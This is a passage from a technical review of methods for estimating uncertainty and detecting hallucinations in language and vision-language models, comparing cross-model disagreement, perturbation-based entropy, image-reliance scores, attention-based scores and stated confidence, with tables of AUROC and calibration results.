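$$\mathrm{AU} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j) \qquad \mathrm{TU} = 1 - \frac{1}{m n^2}\sum_{i,k,j} s(r_k, r^{(i)}_j) \qquad \mathrm{EU} = \mathrm{TU} - \mathrm{AU}$$

In the bridge example, one steady model always answers "1932" and the other always answers "1937", the right year. Suppose four other models answer "1937", "1937", "1932" and "1941", and that similarity is 1 for the same year and 0 otherwise. Both steady models have an AU of 0, but the wrong one has an EU of 0.75 and the right one has an EU of 0.5, so EU distinguishes them.

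Hamidieh and colleagues describe TU as the sum of self-consistency and disagreement. But since EU is defined as TU minus AU, AU, the self-consistency part, cancels out, and TU measures only disagreement with the other models. Self-consistency still affects TU indirectly, because a model whose answers vary widely can't agree closely with any other model.

The main tests used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each of the ten tasks had 100 prompts. Seven tasks were question answering, and the other three were mathematics, translation and summarising. For a fair comparison, TU and AU were both calculated from ten answers, two from each of the five models for TU and all ten from one model for AU. The table gives AUROC on some of the tasks, averaged over the five models.

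| Task | Own answers only (AU) | Epistemic score (EU) | Disagreement with others (TU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions (searches) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA (several facts combined) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (conversations about a text) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

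On its own, EU is often a poor detector of errors. It is useful mainly for the answers that look most certain. When Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the tasks and took the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, the wrong ones had significantly higher EU than the right ones. They plot the two distributions but give no AUROC for this group, which probably contained only a few hundred answers. The same pattern appeared for each model and each task among the third of answers with the lowest AU, so mixing easy and hard tasks doesn't fully explain it.

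Sampling more answers from one model helped less than sampling from several models. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, raising the number of answers from 5 to 20 increased the average AUROC of AU from 0.74 to 0.77, while a single answer from each of five models gave TU an AUROC of 0.89. TU also had a higher AUROC than AU for two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with 0.70 against 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.58 against 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains were smaller when the measures were used to decide which questions a system should decline to answer. When it skipped the most uncertain fifth of questions, accuracy on the rest was 70.2% with TU and 69.0% with AU on TriviaQA, and 69.2% with TU and 66.2% with AU on HotpotQA.

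Models can disagree for reasons other than ignorance. If one model always answers "bus" and another always answers "bicycle", EU is high even though both are right. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and find that the score works best where a question has one correct answer. Disagreement can also raise a model's uncertainty score when it knows more than its peers. On GSM8K, Llama had the highest accuracy of the five models, and its AUROC fell from 0.73 with AU to 0.63 with TU. But on TriviaQA, smaller models still improved error detection for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters.

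### Errors that models share

Models that learn from much the same web pages may learn the same mistakes and so agree on wrong answers. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their score would understate uncertainty in that case. They refer to their analysis of overlap between models, but it measures how often the models get the same questions right, which does not show whether they give the same wrong answers.

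Other evidence suggests that models do not usually share errors. In the text-only tests by Tan and colleagues, one large model repeated fewer than a tenth of another's self-consistent errors. Hamidieh and colleagues also replaced the other companies' models with copies of the tested model with random noise added to their weights. The gains were smaller and less regular, as expected if copies share more errors than independently trained models do. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that using models from different companies worked better than several more complex approaches.

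Still, an average can hide the cases where the objection applies. For instance, models that know nothing about a village church will all tend to guess "St Mary". Shared errors seem most likely on TruthfulQA, which tests widespread misconceptions, and TU gained only about 0.02 there. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain to the many acceptable ways of answering those questions, but shared misconceptions would produce the same result.

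Many open multimodal models get their image tokens from CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, or from one of its descendants, so they could all miss the same detail and agree on a wrong answer. Disagreement would also be harder to interpret than with text alone, because a model that has learned the year a bridge opened may still give a different answer from the others if it misidentifies the bridge.

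### Uncertainty that comes from the picture

A model can give the same answer every time because it has settled on one reading of an unclear picture. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a model that called a bag in a picture a "pouch" every time. When they altered the picture slightly, the answers included "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

Their score, also called visual semantic entropy (VSE), builds on this. They make ten copies of the picture with a small amount of random noise, keep the question unchanged and collect one answer for each copy at a temperature of 1. They then group the answers by meaning and choose the most typical answer in each group, $p_k$. With $w_k$ for a group's share of the answers and $d$ for distance in meaning, the score is

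$$U = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

To test the explanation, the researchers took wrong answers to deliberately misleading pictures and measured how settled the model's image tokens were, by converting each token into probabilities over the vocabulary and averaging the entropies. Where the tokens were most settled, repeated sampling gave low semantic entropy even though every answer was wrong. Adding noise to the picture raised the semantic entropy of these answers by an average of 0.16 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.09 for Gemma 3. This increase helps to detect errors only if noise raises semantic entropy less for right answers than for wrong ones. The AUROC figures below show whether this is the case.

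| Question set | Qwen2.5-VL: semantic entropy | Qwen2.5-VL: VSE | Gemma 3: semantic entropy | Gemma 3: VSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (outside knowledge) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| MM-Vet (varied questions) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| VILP (misleading pictures) | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| VLMs are Biased (misleading pictures) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

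The gains are consistent but range from large to negligible. Seifi and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from blurring the picture. Both results may be right, since blur and pixel noise are different alterations and the question sets also differ, but the benefit evidently depends on the set-up.

It is less clear whether the score measures visual ambiguity. On A-OKVQA, adding noise only to the objects mentioned in the question or answer gave an AUROC of 0.79. Adding noise everywhere except on those objects still gave 0.75, compared with 0.71 with no noise. Noise that left the relevant objects untouched therefore gave more than half the benefit of full-image noise. The misleading pictures also have a right answer that a careful viewer can find, so they are not really ambiguous. Models miss that answer because they rely on learned expectations. Huy and colleagues tested the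 score only against error, and they describe its target as visual ambiguity in some places and epistemic uncertainty in others.

They keep the question fixed because rewording it can outweigh the effect of the picture. They paired several rewordings with several noisy pictures, grouped all the answers by meaning, and checked which rewordings and pictures produced each group. For Qwen2.5-VL on VILP, the most common rewording supplied 54% of the answers in a group on average, and the most common picture supplied 39%. For Gemma 3 the figures were closer, at 37% and 35%. These figures partly depend on how strong they made each alteration, since heavier noise would have given the picture more influence. Sensitivity to wording can also be useful. Kim and colleagues used it to find answers that a model could give under one wording but not another, so rewording may be the better tool when the problem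 is recall.

### Counting the answers that remain

Chun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, separate the question from the picture. Their method, CoMet, first estimates how many answers the question allows before anyone looks at the picture, and then how many of those the picture leaves open. For $K$ candidate answers, the score is

$$u = \underbrace{\log K}_{\text{context}} + \underbrace{2\log Z_1 - \log Z_2}_{\text{multiplicity}}$$

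$Z_1$ is the average probability that a candidate fits the picture, and $Z_2$ is the average of the squared probabilities. The question "What letter is on the bottle?" has 26 candidates. If the picture clearly rules out all but four letters, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are both 4/26 and the score is $\log 4$. If only one remains, the score is 0. In simple cases, the score is the logarithm of the number of answers that remain.

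The same model is used to judge whether each candidate fits, so its ignorance can still affect the score. A model with no knowledge of beetles might give every species name a probability of 0.5. Then $Z_1$ is 0.5, $Z_2$ is 0.25 and the score is $\log K$, the same as if every name were right. If the model accepts only "St Mary" for the church, the score is 0. Chun and colleagues state that their split is not between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

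In practice, they collected 200,000 pairs of pictures and questions and took the candidate answers from similar questions. They trained a small add-on network to predict the terms of the score from the picture and question alone. The network is fast because it doesn't need a generated answer. With Qwen3-VL 2B, the network's average AUROC on three sets of open-ended questions was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a variant of P(true). For detecting unanswerable questions and hallucinations, the averages were 0.75 and 0.67.

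Much of this success depends on a final round of training on about 10,900 questions from MMMU and VQA v2, two of the benchmarks that supplied the test questions. That round raised average AUROC across eight tests from 0.59 to 0.80. A network of the same design trained directly on those questions, without the decomposition, reached 0.77 to 0.78, so the decomposition added 0.02 to 0.03.

The test on unanswerable questions checks what the score is supposed to measure more directly than plain error detection does. Chun and colleagues also confirmed that making a picture more ambiguous raises the multiplicity term and does not change the context term. They did not test either term against missing knowledge. Datasets that label image questions by type of uncertainty, such as CertainlyUncertain, would allow a more direct check of claims about separate sources of uncertainty.

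### One quantity with two names

*Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach of VL-Uncertainty to video, audio and three-dimensional point clouds, for instance by dropping video frames or shifting the pitch of a recording. The score is again the entropy of the grouped answers. It beat ordinary semantic entropy throughout, but its AUROC varied widely. It scored 0.78 on one set of audio tasks, against 0.62 for semantic entropy, 0.67 against 0.59 on a set of video questions, and only 0.56 against 0.53 for GPT-4o on MM-Vet.

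The researchers call this entropy the model's epistemic uncertainty because, they argue, differences between answers grow with uncertainty about the model's parameters. But their experiments vary only the prompts, not the parameters. They also treat variation in the answers under altered prompts as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty in the prompt, so they use the same answers as evidence of both kinds. They checked the score against hallucinated answers but not against any test of what the model knows.

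FUSE, which Zhang and Carlone (2026), in *FUSE*, developed for models that use a CLIP-like encoder, does have two separate sources. For the first, which they call aleatoric, they train an add-on that turns CLIP's fixed description of the picture and question into a range of possible descriptions. A wider range gives a higher estimate of uncertainty, $m_0$, unless the fitted relation between the two is negative. For the second, which they call epistemic, they sample 50 answers and measure the volume that the answers span, much as UMPIRE does, which gives the estimate $\hat u$. Bayes' rule then combines them into a weighted average:

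$$m = \frac{w_0\, m_0 + w_1\, \hat u}{w_0 + w_1}$$

The weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ reflect how precise each estimate is. Hamidieh and colleagues call the spread of one model's answers "aleatoric", while Zhang and Carlone call it "epistemic". Neither name always fits, because the spread comes from several right answers in the street example and from ignorance in the beetle example.

Zhang and Carlone tested FUSE with LLaVA-1.5 13B on three sets of image questions, again only against error:

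| Source | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only ("aleatoric") | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Answers only ("epistemic") | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Both combined | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The combination does best, but the AUROC in the first row is far below 0.5, which means that the encoder's uncertainty was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Reversing the uncertainty score would give an AUROC of 0.77 on OK-VQA, slightly higher than the full method's. The encoder's uncertainty evidently carries information about errors, but it is hard to accept as a measure of how unclear the input is, because it tends to be lower when the model is wrong.

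Zhang and Carlone also show two confident errors that FUSE missed. When they asked what year a plane in a photograph was made, the model answered "1940" and the normalised uncertainty was 0.03. They identify the plane as a Junkers Ju 52 produced in 1930, while the dataset gives 1945 as the right answer. They also asked how many calories a meal contained, which can hardly be determined from a photograph. The model answered "1000" in all five of the samples shown, and FUSE gave an uncertainty of 0.10.

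## Whether a confident answer depends on the image

The model that gave Zhang and Carlone the same calorie count for a meal every time was probably relying on what meals usually contain. In this kind of confident error, which is peculiar to multimodal models, the answer comes from expectation and the picture has little influence on it. A model shown a blue banana and asked its colour may answer "yellow" on every attempt because bananas usually are. Researchers can't tell from token probabilities or repeated answers to the same picture whether the picture affected the answer, so they change or remove the picture and see what happens to the answer.

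### Control pairs in HallusionBench

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HALLUSIONBENCH*, made an early attempt to separate errors caused by a model's expectations from errors in how it reads an image. They wrote 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, 181 of them edited by hand, and arranged the questions in control pairs. Each pair asks the same question with different visual input. If the question needs an image, the pair uses the original and an edited version. If general knowledge could answer it, the model gets the question once without an image and once with an original or edited one.

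The researchers assigned errors mainly by three rules:

- If the model is wrong or unsure about the original picture, they blame vision.
- If it gives a definite wrong answer with no picture, they blame language, meaning what the model learned from text.
- If it is right about the original, or right with no picture, and gives the same answer to an edited picture for which that answer is wrong, they also blame language.

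In one pair about which state lies farthest north, Delaware and Arizona were swapped on the map. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered correctly without a map and gave the same answer with the edited one, so its answer to the edited map was counted as a language error.

GPT-4V answered every version correctly for only 31% of the questions, compared with 16% for random guessing. Its accuracy on edited images was 38%. Guan and colleagues attributed 22% of its failures to language and 46% to vision, and classified the rest as mixed or uncertain.

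The rule about repeated answers gives limited evidence of why a model erred. When a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for the original picture and incorrectly for the edited one, the design of the question determines the label. If the edit changed the right answer, the model must have given the same answer twice, which counts as a language error; otherwise it must have switched answers, which counts as a vision error. A model that used the map but missed the edit would therefore be classed as relying on its knowledge.

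### Answers with no picture at all

Newer models also answer from expectation. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about pictures without attaching any. On average, the models described details of the missing picture without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time.

On six established benchmarks, four multimodal models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy when researchers removed the images or video. Those figures are not adjusted for lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD benchmark, for example, had only yes-or-no questions in this test, so random guessing would score about 50%, which is 71% of the accuracy of a model that scored 70% with images. But guessing doesn't explain the whole result. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess,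 it was less accurate than when they removed the picture without saying so, on all three benchmarks they tried. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models use cues in the questions that they don't use when openly guessing, but do not claim that models never use images.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation based on training. If the question alone makes the answer fairly predictable, a model that ignores the picture can score almost as well on the standard training objective as one that uses it. On 46% of the questions across ten subject areas, at least one of five models was right without the picture. Having the picture raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points, so a model's reliance on expectation in one area is a poor guide to its reliance in another.

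### HalluPrism's three scores

Expectation is only one possible source of a confident error. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a street scene with a traffic cone to the right of a parked car. When asked whether the cone is to the left of the car, the model confidently answers "yes". The cone may be too small or blurred to see properly, the model may be answering from the question alone, or it may recognise both objects but confuse their positions.

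HalluPrism runs the model again under altered conditions and computes three scores. With $c$ for the model's confidence in its original answer (the geometric mean of the token probabilities), they are

$$V = 0.6\,\bar f + 0.4\min(2\,\overline{\Delta c},\,1) \qquad L = \min\!\left(\frac{c_{\text{blank}}}{c},\,1\right) \qquad A = 0.4\,P_g + 0.6\,P_r$$

$V$ measures sensitivity to image damage. The researchers run the model on blurred, cropped, darkened and noisy versions of the picture, much as in the degradation test that Khang Vo and colleagues used. $\bar f$ is the share of these four runs in which the answer changes, and $\overline{\Delta c}$ is the average change in confidence.

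$L$ is the share of its confidence that the model keeps when a blank image replaces the picture.

$A$ measures instability under two checks. In the grounding check, the model describes the picture before answering, and $P_g$ is the change in confidence, capped at 0.5, plus another 0.5 if the answer changes. The relation check reverses the relation in the question, here from "left" to "right", and $P_r$ is 1 if the model still gives the same answer. If the question has no relation to reverse, $A$ equals $P_g$.

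The table shows a possible set of results for the cone, with invented numbers.

| Run | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | yes | 0.95 |
| Blurred | no | 0.60 |
| Cropped | yes | 0.90 |
| Darkened | yes | 0.80 |
| With added noise | yes | 0.85 |
| Blank image | no | 0.90 |
| Description first, then answer | yes | 0.85 |
| "Is the cone to the right of the car?" | yes | not used |

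One of the four damaged pictures changes the answer, and confidence changes by 0.1625 on average, so $V = 0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.325 = 0.28$. $L$ is $0.90/0.95 \approx 0.95$. $P_g$ is 0.10 from the grounding check and $P_r$ is 1 from the relation check, so $A = 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64$.

The cone can't be on both sides of the car, so the high $A$ suggests the model has confused their positions, but a model that answers "yes" to everything would also have a high $A$. $L$ is the largest of the three scores, but that means little because it was the largest for 99.7% of the answers in the study. Prakash and colleagues compare each score with its average for the same model and benchmark to decide which one stands out.

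The study tested Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and two versions of LLaVA on 14,610 questions, which gave 58,440 answers. About 62% of the questions came from POPE, which asks whether a named object is in a picture. The rest came from HallusionBench; VSR, which has true-or-false statements about spatial relations; and VizWiz, which has questions blind people asked about their own photographs.

### Why confidence on a blank image proves little

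$L$ does not take into account which answer the model gives. In the cone example, $L$ is 0.95 even though the answer changes from "yes" to "no" when the image is replaced with a blank one, so the image evidently mattered. This was common in the study. Average $L$ was at least 0.91 for every model and benchmark, but the answer to the blank image matched the original answer only 52% of the time. About 29% would have matched by chance, given how often each answer occurred.

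High confidence can be the right response to a blank image. If a POPE question is whether there is a dog in the picture, "no" is correct for a blank image. VizWiz allows the answer "unanswerable", which is correct for most questions about a blank image. In both cases, the model's confidence may depend on the image.

Prakash and colleagues also tried a stricter $L$ that is zero unless the answer stays the same. This fixes the problem in the cone example, but an unchanged answer still doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. A model shown an ordinary banana may use the image to answer "yellow", then give the same answer from expectation when the image is removed.

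A change in the answer when a picture is added doesn't prove that the model used the picture properly. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) point out that the picture may lead the model to invent something different. They label their data by comparing answers with and without the picture, but call the result a proxy. They also suspect that a model answering without a picture may either follow cues in the text or form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. A picture of a blue banana is a better test than a blank image, because a model that uses the picture should answer "blue" and one that guesses should answer "yellow".

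### What the three scores predict

Prakash and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a "failure family" from confidence, from the three scores, or from both. Every classifier was also given the identity of the model that produced the answer. The table gives the AUROC within each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What the classifier had to separate | Confidence | $V$, $L$, $A$ | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
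| HallusionBench | Questions about attributes or objects | 0.634 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| VizWiz | Answerable or unanswerable questions | 0.707 | 0.817 | 0.825 |
| POPE | Wrong or right answers | 0.823 | 0.839 | 0.860 |
| VSR | Wrong or right answers | 0.722 | 0.724 | 0.735 |

The gains are largest on HallusionBench and VizWiz, but the categories in those datasets describe the question and include correct answers. The results show that models react differently to different kinds of question when the input changes. They don't directly show that the scores can explain why an answer was wrong.

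When the researchers pooled all the benchmarks, the AUROC, averaged over each category against the rest, rose from 0.78 using confidence to 0.95 using the three scores. However, the category largely follows from the benchmark. Every POPE question belongs to "object hallucination" and every VSR question to "spatial error", whether or not the model answered correctly, and 86.5% of the answers in the "object hallucination" category were correct. A classifier given only the benchmark each question came from reached 0.976, so the 0.95 could come largely from differences in the three scores between benchmarks.

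In a stricter analysis, the researchers counted correct answers as "no failure" and gave the classifier the benchmark, the model and the confidence as inputs from the start. Adding the three scores then raised the AUROC from 0.847 to 0.853 and macro-F1, which weights rare and common categories equally, from 0.31 to 0.35. The scores help, but much less than the pooled figure suggests.

They also trained error detectors on three benchmarks and tested them on the fourth. AUROC was 0.20 to 0.34 with confidence and 0.33 to 0.49 with the three scores, always below 0.5. Right and wrong seem to have been swapped in this test, because subtracting the confidence figures from 1 gives 0.66 to 0.80, close to how well confidence ranks answers within each benchmark. If so, confidence carries over well to new benchmarks, and the three scores do worse, at 0.51 to 0.67.

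The three scores also fail to isolate three separate causes. Prakash and colleagues ruined one part of the input at a time, for instance by replacing the question with an unrelated one about the capital of France, and checked whether the matching score changed most. It did in 18 of 48 checks, when 16 would be expected if each score were equally likely to change most. When they ruined the picture, $V$ changed most in 11 of 16 checks, but it fell every time, presumably because further damage makes little difference to an already ruined picture. When they made changes meant to affect $A$, it changed most in five of 16 checks, and by 0.003 or less in all five. The researchers accept that the scores are entangled and say that they should be read together as a pattern of behaviour.

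A small comparison with human judgement supports the same conclusion. Annotators found a clear source of trouble in 107 of 200 answers. The score that stood out most matched their judgement in 39 of these cases. Always choosing confusion between picture and text, the category that includes mix-ups like the cone's position, would have matched it in 71.

### Naming an error and predicting one

A score can identify the kind of error a model makes without helping to predict whether an answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about blurred photographs and 100 about left and right, and gets 80 correct in each group. A score that reflects only which group a question belongs to identifies the kind of every error, but its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5. Confidence can detect errors without identifying their kind.

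Prakash and colleagues found a similar split when they used the three scores to adjust confidence. They tried three fixed formulas, including

$$c_{\max} = c\,\bigl(1 - \max(V, L, A)\bigr)$$

Across all answers, confidence alone ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.767 for the best formula and 0.638 for $c_{\max}$. Confidence alone beat the best formula in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The loss in accuracy was greatest among the answers ranked most likely to be right. A system that answered only the top 5% of questions would have an error rate of 1.8% using confidence and 29% using $c_{\max}$.

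This follows from the formula. When $L$ is the largest score, $c_{\max}$ reduces to $c - c_{\text{blank}}$, the drop in confidence when the image is blanked. In the cone example, this drop is 0.05. If confidence on the blank image were 0.94 instead of 0.90, the drop would be 0.01, so a trivial difference in confidence would reduce $c_{\max}$ to a fifth of its value. Because $L$ is near 1 for almost every answer, such differences can determine much of the ranking.

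The scores hold some information about correctness, even though these formulas failed. On POPE, adding the three scores to confidence helped the trained classifier separate wrong answers from right ones. Training can find useful weights for the scores, at least on the benchmark that supplied the training data.

The researchers also used the scores to choose a correction: sharpening the picture, telling the model not to guess, or having it check the relation. Overall accuracy was 76.6% with no correction, 75.9% with the chosen correction, and 75.7% with an instruction to think step by step on every question. Choosing a correction mainly helped to avoid the harm that the step-by-step instruction could cause. On VSR, that instruction cut Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 87.4% to 76.2%, while the chosen corrections kept it at 87.6%.

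### Measuring how much the image reduces uncertainty

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, add a measure of dependence on the image directly to an uncertainty score. Their method, also called VAUQ, uses attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. It finds the image tokens that received the most attention while the model wrote its answer, hides them, and measures the uncertainty of the same answer again:

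$$\mathrm{IS} = H_{\text{masked}} - H_{\text{image}} \qquad\qquad s = H_{\text{image}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{IS}$$

$H$ is the average token entropy, IS is the image-information score, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. A higher $s$ means the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose one model calls the blue banana "yellow" and another calls it "blue", both with an entropy of 0.10. Hiding the banana raises the entropy to 0.12 for "yellow" and to 0.60 for "blue". With an $\alpha$ of 0.6, $s$ is 0.09 for "yellow" and −0.20 for "blue", so it separates the two answers, which entropy alone can't do.

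Park and colleagues tested this on ViLP, which pairs each question with a picture that fits common knowledge and others that contradict it. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5 7B, picture fits | LLaVA-1.5 7B, picture contradicts | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, picture fits | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, picture contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
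| Image-information score | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Both combined | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Entropy performs no better than chance when the picture contradicts expectation, which is direct evidence that these models can give confident answers that the picture rules out. The image-information score works on such pictures but is weak on ordinary ones, where an answer based on expectation is usually right. Combining the two measures is a compromise that does worse on contradictory pictures than the image-information score alone.

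Across four models and four benchmarks, VAUQ had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 comparisons with methods including semantic entropy and VL-Uncertainty. With LLaVA-1.5 7B, it takes 0.7 seconds per question, compared with 7 for semantic entropy. But the researchers used validation data to choose $\alpha$ and the share of image tokens to hide for each model and benchmark. The chosen values of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.1 to 2, which suggests that the best weight depends on how often the picture matters. In one check, using settings chosen on a different benchmark lowered the AUROC only from 0.73 to 0.72.

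A high image-information score shows that the picture made the model more certain, but the model may still have misread it. If a model misreads "10 mg" on a blurred medicine label as "70 mg", hiding the digits will probably raise the model's entropy, and VAUQ will then score the wrong answer as firmly grounded in the image.

### Expectation from the model's own words

In a long description, expectation can also come from what the model has already written. After mentioning a table and plates, it may add a fork that isn't in the picture. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida, developed the Prelim Attention Score to detect such objects. For an object word at position $k$, the score is

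$$\mathrm{PAS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N}\;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{earlier output}} a^{(h)}_{k,j}$$

Here $a^{(h)}_{k,j}$ is the attention weight that links the object word to token $j$ in attention head $h$, and $N$ is the number of heads in the model's first layer. The weights over the image, the instruction, the start marker and the model's earlier output add up to 1, so PAS is the share that goes to the earlier output. A high score means the object is more likely to be invented.

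The researchers asked three older models with 7 billion parameters to describe photographs from two collections. PAS had an average AUROC of 0.85 for detecting invented objects, compared with 0.80 for a score based on attention to the image and 0.67 for token entropy. They also estimated how much the image reduced uncertainty about each object word, by comparing the model's prediction with its average prediction for a set of other pictures. This is similar to Park and colleagues' subtraction, but uses other pictures instead of a masked one. Their estimate had an AUROC of 0.75, or 0.82 when they compared logits. It needed dozens of extra runs on the larger collection, while PAS needs none.

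It is less clear that PAS measures reliance on the model's own words. In the first layer, attention to the instruction worked just as well (0.85 on one of the collections), and attention to the start marker nearly as well (0.84). One possible reason is that attention is spread over more earlier output as the description gets longer. If invented objects tend to appear late in a description, all of these scores could partly be measuring position.

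Clark (2026) suggests in *Seeing Or Guessing?*, a news item from the laboratory, that PAS could eventually support checks in medical imaging and engineering. The experiments covered only whether objects existed in everyday photographs, and Hoang-Xuan and colleagues leave visual question answering to future work. The score would need changes for short answers. The first word of an answer has no earlier output to attend to, so PAS is always zero for a plain "yes" or "no".

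## Confidence that the model states in words

The attention scores in PAS and VAUQ require access to a model's internals, but anyone can ask a model to state its confidence. If a user asks for the year a bridge opened and for a confidence from 0 to 100, the model may write "1932" and then "90". This stated confidence requires only a few extra tokens and works with commercial models whose token probabilities users can't see.

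When a model answers "1932" and states its confidence as 90, the "90" comes from the same softmax as any other token. The number may reflect something inside the model that tracks whether 1932 is right, or the model may produce it because it has learned that replies to such requests usually contain a number like 90. In the first case, the number should change with the answer's chances of being right, while in the second it should be much the same every time.

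### The early case for asking

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, gave early evidence that stated confidence can track accuracy. They asked five text-only chat models for a best guess and the probability that it was right. They also estimated each model's own probability by sampling ten answers and taking the share of the most common one. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for the sampled estimate. On TruthfulQA, both were poor, at 0.35 for stated confidence and 0.45 for the sampled estimate. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, lowered the ECE of stated confidence there to 0.20.

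The baseline was weak, however. Developers had tuned all five models with human feedback, and Tian and colleagues showed with Llama 2 that this tuning damages the calibration of a model's probabilities. Stated confidence also did little to improve the ranking of answers, which the researchers measured by having a system answer its most confident questions first and averaging its accuracy over all levels of coverage. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 scored 0.94 with stated confidence and 0.95 with the sampled estimate, while Claude 1 scored 0.84 and 0.92.

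### The same high number for harder questions

Results on questions about images are less encouraging. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked multimodal models to reason step by step, give an answer and state their confidence in it. The table shows some of the results on MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU) and MathVision (competition problems with diagrams).

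| Model | MMMU-Pro: accuracy | MMMU-Pro: ECE | MathVision: accuracy | MathVision: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |

When a model is overconfident at every level, ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the accuracy and ECE columns gives the average confidence. For GPT-4.1 the sum is about 97% on both sets, although its accuracy was 22 points lower on the second, which suggests that its stated confidence depends little on its accuracy. OpenAI's o3 was less confident on MathVision than on MMMU-Pro. Its average confidence must have been at least 69% on MMMU-Pro and at most 67% on MathVision, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. Xuan and colleagues credit o3's training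 to reason with images, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to confirm this.

Most models were also worse calibrated when the same content came as a picture instead of text, for instance as the graph of a function instead of its equation. Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.43 with pictures and 0.20 with text. When Xuan and colleagues had the model describe the picture and rate its confidence in the description before answering, the ECE with pictures fell to 0.37, but accuracy also rose by 3 points, which probably explains about half of the improvement.

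The problem persists in newer models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested four multimodal models on real and synthetic legal evidence, and all four tended to be less accurate when they stated more confidence. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it stated a confidence of 5 and 29% of the time when it stated 7, which it did far more often. In the twelve-model comparison by Seifi and colleagues, too, most stated scores were the maximum.

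### Damaged photographs

Stated confidence is most useful if it falls when the picture gets worse. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) reports that models' confidence stays surprisingly stable as noise destroys the part of the picture containing the answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares stated confidence with average token probability as photographs deteriorate.

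He showed a hundred food photographs to two models with about 2 billion parameters each, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, and had them choose among four dishes for each photograph. He repeated the test after damaging the photographs in six ways (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and loss of resolution), each at three strengths. Including the undamaged photographs, this gave 19 conditions and 3,800 predictions. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. The table gives its results in five conditions, with the number of errors calculated from its accuracy.

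| Photographs | Errors in about 100 answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Moderate darkness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe darkness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

In severe darkness, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below chance. Stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and token probability by 0.06, so neither reflected much of the drop in accuracy. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, and its token probability had an AUROC of 0.54. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before giving the image to the model.

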